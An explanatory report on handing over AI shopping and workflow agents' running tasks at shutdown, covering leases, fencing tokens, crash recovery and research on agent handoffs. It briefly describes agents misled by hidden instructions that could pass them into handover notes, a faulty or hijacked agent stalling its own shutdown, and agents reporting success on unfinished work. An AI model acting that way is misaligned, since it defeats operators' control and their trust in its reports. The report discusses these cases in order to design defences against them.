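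American Express plans to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered and submits the customer's authenticated instructions. But ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that cardholders may be unable to claim when their instructions are subjective or impossible to verify, such as a request for the "best" product. Amex has designed a system for recording customers' intentions in detail, but it had no live integrations as of October.

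Signed records can also omit the cause of a bad purchase. AP2's mandates don't contain the text that Birch's agent read before it acted, and an investigator would need that text to find out whether a hidden instruction had misled the agent.

Companies can prevent many misunderstandings by giving instructions that software can test. The instruction "Remove a row only if its payment number has already appeared" would have kept the 100 payments from being removed. Cedar's agent could also have sent Birch a random sample of 20 rows it proposed to remove, and waited for a signed answer. Since 100 of the 400 rows were wrong, there was only about a 0.3% chance that the sample would contain none of them. Somebody at Birch would still have had to notice that the payment numbers were different.

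## Handing over a running task at shutdown

Birch could answer Alder's complaint the next morning because its records had survived, but the agent that wrote the report may have been shut down by then. Companies replace agents when a better model comes out, a contract ends or something goes wrong, and any of these can happen in the middle of a job. Suppose Birch switches its agent off at 12:30 and starts another. The new agent has to find out what Cedar has delivered, whether anybody has paid for it and how much of Alder's $400 is left, and then finish the report by 15:00.

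### Four kinds of shutdown

| Shutdown | Example | Warning | What the old agent can still contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned retirement | Birch moves to a newer model | Hours to weeks | It can finish a step and write notes |
| Expiry of an agreement | Birch's contract with Alder, or with its model provider, ends | Usually a known date | The same, until that date |
| Emergency stop | Birch finds the agent following hidden instructions | None | Nothing that anyone should rely on |
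| Crash | The agent's server fails | None | Whatever it had already saved |

The old agent's notes are probably accurate but incomplete after a crash, whereas they may be false after an emergency stop. Birch cannot assume in either case that the agent has stopped, because a server that appears to be down may only have lost its connection to Birch and may still be sending requests to Cedar.

Whatever the reason for a shutdown, it must never wait for the task to finish or for the agent to agree. If unfinished work could delay it, a faulty or hijacked agent could keep running indefinitely by repeatedly starting another step. Birch can allow a grace period of, say, ten minutes, but ordinary software outside the agent has to end that period on time.

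Everything the successor needs must therefore be saved outside the agent before shutdown. Du and colleagues recommend storing the task's identity, its dependencies, references to operations under way and the conditions for acceptance outside any agent's conversation. They warn that this can't recover information that nobody saved, or make a new model behave like the old one. They run agents on X-ray instruments and haven't measured how well their advice works.

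Some of the simplest A2A software doesn't meet this condition. The sample agents in Ghumare's guide keep their tasks in the program's memory, so a crash would erase them. That is fine for a demonstration, but Birch should store its tasks in a database.

### What the successor needs to know

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026, preprint) measures how much work a successor agent repeats when it gets no notes. The researchers gave one agent 75 programming tasks and interrupted it at up to three points in each: after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This left 181 half-finished tasks. Three successor models each took over every one of these four times: with the files alone, the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, and a structured note under fixed headings. This made 2,172 runs in all.

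| Successor model | Files alone | Full log | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 steps, 46.4% solved | 41 steps, 52.5% | 53 steps, 51.4% | 55 steps, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 steps, 42.5% solved | 21 steps, 49.2% | 33 steps, 44.2% | 39 steps, 43.6% |
| Devstral | 175 steps, 34.3% solved | 73 steps, 49.2% | 123 steps, 43.6% | 125 steps, 44.8% |

Step counts are medians, and a step is one action by the model or one tool result. With every kind of record, the successor did less work and processed 42–63% less text. The effect on the share of tasks solved was smaller, and for the summary and the structured note it was statistically significant only with Devstral. The full log did best overall, but it required a starting prompt of about 87,000 characters, compared with roughly 10,000 for either kind of note.

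The solved rate overstates how often successors finished the work, because the first agent had already solved the problem in 61 of the 181 cases and the successor only had to leave the solution alone. In the 110 cases that still needed finishing, successors with only the files succeeded 13.6–23.6% of the time, and the best kind of record raised this to 23.6–28.2%. Programming is also relatively easy to take over, because a successor that doubts a test result can run the test again, whereas Birch's successor can't pay Cedar again to see whether the payment works.

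For the supplier report, a handover record after a planned stop might contain these entries:

| Entry | In the example | Where the successor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and limits | A supplier report by 15:00, within $400 | Alder's delegation record |
| Finished work | Cleaned dataset, accepted at 12:25, with its hash | Delivery record |
| Open work | Rate the suppliers, write the report, deliver it | Alder's original request |
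| Operations in progress | One credit search, sent at 12:29, no answer yet | The company that sells the searches |
| Money | $240 spent, $160 free; Cedar paid at 12:31 | Ledger and payment receipt |
| Promises | Objections to Cedar's data within three working days | Birch's contract with Cedar |
| Doubts | 12 suppliers changed their names during the year | Cedar's delivery statement |
| Task numbers | Alder's task with Birch, Birch's task with Cedar | A2A task data at each company |

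The last column matters most, since the successor should be able to confirm each entry without relying on the old agent. In the experiment, KC and Budathoki presented the notes as historical evidence and told successors to inspect the files before relying on the notes. Birch has another reason to check the notes. If a hidden instruction misled the old agent, it could copy the instruction into its notes and mislead the successor too.

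The record must also include the version of everything the old agent worked from. Wang and colleagues list as one failure an agent resuming from a saved point after the underlying design has changed. If Alder corrected its supplier records at noon, a successor that resumed from an 11:00 save would analyse the uncorrected ones.

### A planned handover

Ordinary control software at Birch should run the procedure. The old agent can help, but no step should depend on it.

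1. Refuse new work. At 12:30, the software stops giving the old agent new tasks.
2. Finish or pause operations in progress. A short calculation can finish. A long one stops at a point from which the successor can resume. When the ten minutes are up, the software marks anything still running as "outcome unknown".
3. Settle payments. Birch pays Cedar the accepted $90 and saves the receipt. If no reply comes, it saves the payment identifier and the exact request.
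4. Write the handover record. The software fills in the task numbers, hashes and amounts from stored records, and the old agent may add its doubts.
5. Issue the successor its own delegation. Alder signs a new grant that names the successor's key.
6. Move the reservations. The ledger reassigns them in one indivisible operation, so that no other agent can take the money in between.
7. Block the old agent's writes. From now on, every service refuses its attempts to change data or spend money.
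8. Notify the partners. Alder and Cedar learn which agent now acts for Birch, and Alder revokes the old grant.
9. Confirm. The services report that they have applied the block, and the successor checks the record against the ledger. It starts work only after that.

The old agent can't just pass its authority to the successor in step 5. Alder's grant allowed one further delegation, and using it on the successor would leave the successor with no right to involve Cedar. Alder could avoid signing again by addressing the original grant to Birch's company key and allowing one more delegation. Birch could then appoint a successor even if nobody at Alder was available, but Alder would have less control over which agent holds its authority.

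If Cedar is still cleaning the data at step 8, the successor should sign Cedar a new grant before Alder revokes the one that Cedar's current grant depends on. Otherwise Cedar's agent would lose access to the payment table halfway through.

### Keeping two agents from acting at once

A lease is a permission that lapses unless it is renewed. Suppose the old agent needs a five-minute lease to spend money. Birch's software can stop the spending by no longer renewing the lease, even if no message can reach the agent. If clocks may disagree by up to one minute, the successor can safely get its own lease six minutes after the last renewal.

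A lease alone leaves a small gap in which both agents can act. The old agent might check its lease, find ten seconds left and prepare a payment just before its server freezes for two minutes. When the server recovers, the agent sends the payment without checking again, though the successor may have already started work.

Rising version numbers close this gap if the services check them. Birch gives the old agent's lease the number 7 and the successor's the number 8, and each request carries its sender's number. The ledger and the payment gateway store the highest number they have received and reject any request with a lower one, so the late payment fails even if it looks valid to the old agent. Engineers call such a number a fencing token. It has to be part of the signed lease, or the old agent could put a 9 on its own request.

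A service that has not received number 8 will still accept number 7. Birch's software should therefore send number 8 to every service, including Alder's file server, before the successor starts. Services that don't check the number, such as an ordinary card processor, must sit behind a gateway that does, and the old agent must not be able to bypass the gateway.

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conference demonstration paper, describes a similar system built for a smart home. One "root" agent issues a short lease for each change to a device. The lease specifies the agent that may act, the device, the permitted operation and its range of values, an expiry time, and the version of the home's recorded state that the decision was based on. The software in front of each device refuses a command if the lease has expired, doesn't cover the action or refers to an outdated version. A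 separate agent, which can't control any device, keeps the shared record.

In the demonstration, the researchers restarted an agent, and it tried to repeat a command from before the restart. The root agent refused because the recorded state had since changed. The system rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid leases, with no false refusals. Checking a lease took less than a hundredth of a millisecond. Ten refusals in one home show that the mechanism works but are too few to show how often it fails. Zhan and colleagues also assume that agents may crash but never cheat, and that one root agent issues every lease. Alder, Birch and Cedar share no agent that could do this, so each company's servers would have to accept the numbers that Birch assigns to its own agents.

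Tying a lease to a version of the data catches a mistake that numbering the agents would miss: the successor may be the right agent but act on old information. For instance, it might buy a dataset ten minutes after Alder has cut the budget. However, if the record changes often, agents must keep requesting new leases.

### What the successor can spend at 12:30

If Cedar is still working, the successor inherits $130 to spend from the 12:30 ledger, plus the $120 reservation, which it must honour. If Birch has already closed Cedar's part at $90, the successor inherits $160 to spend and no reservation.

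Alder's new grant should account for the money already spent. Its ceiling should be $250 (the $130 plus the $120) if Cedar is still running, and $160 if Cedar's part is closed. If Alder reused the old $400 ceiling, the ledger would still stop the successor from overspending, but a seller who saw only the grant would think Birch had far more to spend than it did.

### Finding out what happened after a crash

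Suppose the old agent's server crashes at 12:31, just after the $90 payment to Cedar has gone through and before the agent has saved the receipt. The successor finds Birch's signed acceptance and Cedar's final charge of $90 but no receipt, so it concludes that nobody has paid Cedar. It reserves $90 of the free $160 and sends a payment with a new identifier, which the provider accepts as a separate payment.

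Cedar now has $180. The ledger shows $330 spent and $70 free, which still adds up to $400, so a check of the totals wouldn't reveal the error. The successor wrongly treated a missing receipt as a missing payment. The old agent's software had saved an identifier before it paid, and the successor should have asked the provider about that identifier.

After a crash or an emergency stop, Birch therefore has to change the order of the steps:

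1. Block the old agent first. The software raises the version number, revokes the agent's tokens and key, and cuts off its server.
2. Freeze the budget. It releases no reservations and makes no payments.
3. List everything the old agent might have started, using the ledger, the gateway's log and the A2A tasks.
4. Ask whoever would have noticed each effect. The payment provider knows about the $90, and Cedar knows which tasks it accepted.
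5. Sort the actions into those that took effect, those that didn't and those nobody can settle yet. Money for the last group stays reserved, and a person decides what to do if the answer never comes.
6. Write the handover record from these answers, then give the successor its delegation and reservations, notify the partners and confirm, as in a planned handover.

The provider may take an hour to answer. While waiting, the successor can analyse data it already has but shouldn't pay Cedar. This may delay the report, but a late report is usually easier to put right than a payment that can't be reversed.

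In HearthNet, the root agent treats another agent as unresponsive once its regular signals have been missing for two consecutive intervals. It then reads the shared log and sorts the agent's subtasks into confirmed, in flight and blocked. It closes the confirmed ones. It gives an in-flight subtask to another agent if a capable one can get a new lease, and otherwise queues it or shows it to a person. This is sensible for lights, since setting a lamp to 60% twice does no harm, but the same procedure could pay Cedar the $90 twice.

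Du and colleagues are more careful and want the coordinating software to check with the service that performed an operation before submitting it again. They point out that stable identifiers don't guarantee that an outside effect happens exactly once, and that an operation across several systems may be only half complete. For example, the successor might find that Cedar received an order but the ledger never reserved money for it. Someone then has to decide whether to fund the order or withdraw it.

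### *Do Not Restart*: completing only the remaining work

A successor that knows what happened may still not do the rest of the task. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) proposes a way to check for this before the successor changes anything. The paper studies tasks that a cheap model starts and a stronger one finishes.

In one example, a user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model selects an invoice, the user confirms it and the payment succeeds. A second model takes over before the receipt is sent. If it restarts the task, it could pay the same invoice twice or choose a different one and override the user's decision. If it reports success without sending the receipt, the task is left unfinished.

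The method separates fixed progress from open work. Fixed progress consists of choices that someone has confirmed, B, and effects that a trusted receipt supports, K. A confirmed choice counts even if no money has moved yet. Open work, O, is everything in the original request that remains undone. A continuation σ from the current state s is valid only if

Exec(σ; s) ∧ Preserve(σ; B, K) ∧ Complete(σ; O)

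In words, it must be possible to carry out from the current state, leave the fixed progress unchanged, and complete all the open work. In the supplier report, Cedar's accepted dataset and the $90 payment are fixed, while the ratings, the report and its delivery are open.

The procedure has three stages:

1. Software builds a contract from the request, the history, the receipts and the public descriptions of the tools. The contract lists the fixed progress, the open obligations, the effects still allowed and the tools that may produce them. Fixed rules extract the obligations where the tasks are well structured, and a language model does so for conversations. The software freezes the contract before it asks the successor for a plan.
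2. The successor plans all the remaining work, trying it on a copy of the environment where one is available. If a step needs a value that doesn't exist yet, such as the number of a message it will send, the plan refers to the step that will produce it.
3. The software checks the whole plan against the contract before it allows any live change. It then runs the steps and counts an obligation as met only when a live receipt confirms it.

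The order matters because a successor that writes its own to-do list can leave something off without noticing. A guard that checks one action at a time could stop Birch's successor from paying Cedar again, but it couldn't detect that the plan never delivers the report. Comparing the full plan with a separate list reveals the omission.

If the software rejects a plan, the successor can submit another against the same contract. If a live step fails, the attempt ends, and the software doesn't undo what has already happened. The next attempt needs a new contract based on the new state.

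Deng and colleagues tested the method on five collections of multi-step tasks, including retail and airline customer service. When GPT-5.4-mini handed over to GPT-5.5, the average score was 70.8%, against 69.6% for GPT-5.5 alone, and the average cost was 34.6% of GPT-5.5's. With GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, the method scored 70.8%, against 70.0% for Sol alone, at 22.0% of the cost. When Claude Haiku 4.5 began the work and Sol finished it, the pair scored five points below Sol alone and cost 57.4% as much, probably because the first model left more mistakes behind.

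For handovers, the more useful experiment is the one that started GPT-5.5 from the same interrupted states and added one stage at a time:

| How GPT-5.5 took over | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, without the method | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With a frozen contract | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With a contract and a full plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| With both, and the checks on the plan and its execution | 70.8% | $38.80 |

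When the stronger model took over directly, it scored barely higher than the 58.5% GPT-5.4-mini reached by finishing alone. Half-finished work therefore helps a stronger model little unless it comes with information on what is settled and what is open. The checks added more than either of the earlier stages.

These averages include tasks with no handover, for which they use the first model's result. The handover took place in only 59.6% of tasks on average, ranging from 20% in retail to 93.3% in Agent-Diff, a set of office-software tasks.

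The contract is the weakest stage. It correctly recorded all 50 confirmed choices in an audit sample, but included only 62 of 68 required changes. Later checks blocked four of the six omissions; in the other two cases, the agent reported success on unfinished work. Deng and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that a completed run satisfies its contract, but the run satisfies the user's original request only if the contract is complete.

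The checks worked well. All 124 interventions came before the first live change, and only two of the 43 rejected plans were actually acceptable. None of 50 approved plans contained an unsupported change, but with a sample this small the true rate could still be nearly 6%.

The method alone wouldn't have prevented the second $90 payment. It identifies an effect by its receipt, so a payment whose receipt was lost would probably appear in the contract as open work, and the successor would plan to pay again. Birch would have to check with the payment provider before building the contract. The experiments also covered only a single handover inside one operator's system, with no crashes and no second company. Deng and colleagues say they will release the code.

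### Why CancelTask doesn't transfer a task

A caller can use A2A's CancelTask operation to ask an agent to stop a task in progress, and the operation returns the task's data. According to Google Cloud's reference page *Method*, whose wording predates version 1.0, the caller should expect no more updates if the agent supports cancellation. Like every task state, "cancelled" is only the agent's own report, and Du and colleagues advise against assuming that a requested cancellation has happened until someone has confirmed it.

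According to Ghumare, cancelling a task that has already ended produces an error, TaskNotCancelableError. If Birch tries to cancel at 12:10 just as Cedar finishes, the error gives Birch a reason to look for a delivery before assuming that it owes nothing.

CancelTask is usually the wrong operation for a handover because the successor would have to open a new task, and Cedar might start the cleaning again and charge for it again. The operations in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* include sending messages and reading, listing and cancelling tasks, but none transfers a task to another agent. CancelTask also doesn't move a reservation or produce a handover record. Google Cloud's version requires an empty request body, while Agno's, according to the vendor's *Cancel Agent Task* documentation, treats an empty body as invalid and needs the task and context numbers. Birch should therefore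 test the call with each partner before an emergency.

Keeping the tasks open is better. Alder can't see which program answers at Birch's address, so the successor can continue the report under the same task number if Birch has stored the task's data. The successor can also take over as Cedar's customer if Cedar accepts its credentials, but two defaults described by Ghumare could interfere.

By default, a request for work doesn't return until the task ends or pauses. If the old agent crashed while waiting for Cedar, it might never have saved Cedar's task number. Birch can prevent this by asking for an immediate reply. A successor without the number can ask Cedar to list its tasks.

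Cedar may also send its updates to a web address that the old agent registered. The receiving program is supposed to check that each update concerns a task it created, so the successor, which did not create the task, could discard the notice that the dataset is ready. The successor should import the old task numbers, register its own address and ask Cedar once for the task's current state, in case it missed an update.

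### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

An agent may also have to hand over its work because a supplier withdraws the model it runs on. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026) announced that the company would stop providing models to Cursor, a popular programming tool. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days later, which it described as the longest notice its contract allowed. It would provide no new models in the meantime.

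OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership, so Cursor's customers faced a deadline because of a sale they had no part in. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reported that OpenAI had outlined several other ways to use its models inside Cursor, and that the date might still change.

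On 12 November, the planned cut-off date, OpenAI extended the access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The cut-off never took effect, so it interrupted no tasks.

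OpenAI's notice gave a date but no time of day and no rule for tasks already running. If Birch's agent had depended on that access, Birch would have had to decide when to stop accepting jobs that might run past the deadline. It could have tested a successor on another model in October and prepared the handover records. If it had also left the old agent's leases in place until the access actually ended, it would have had nothing to undo when the extension came.
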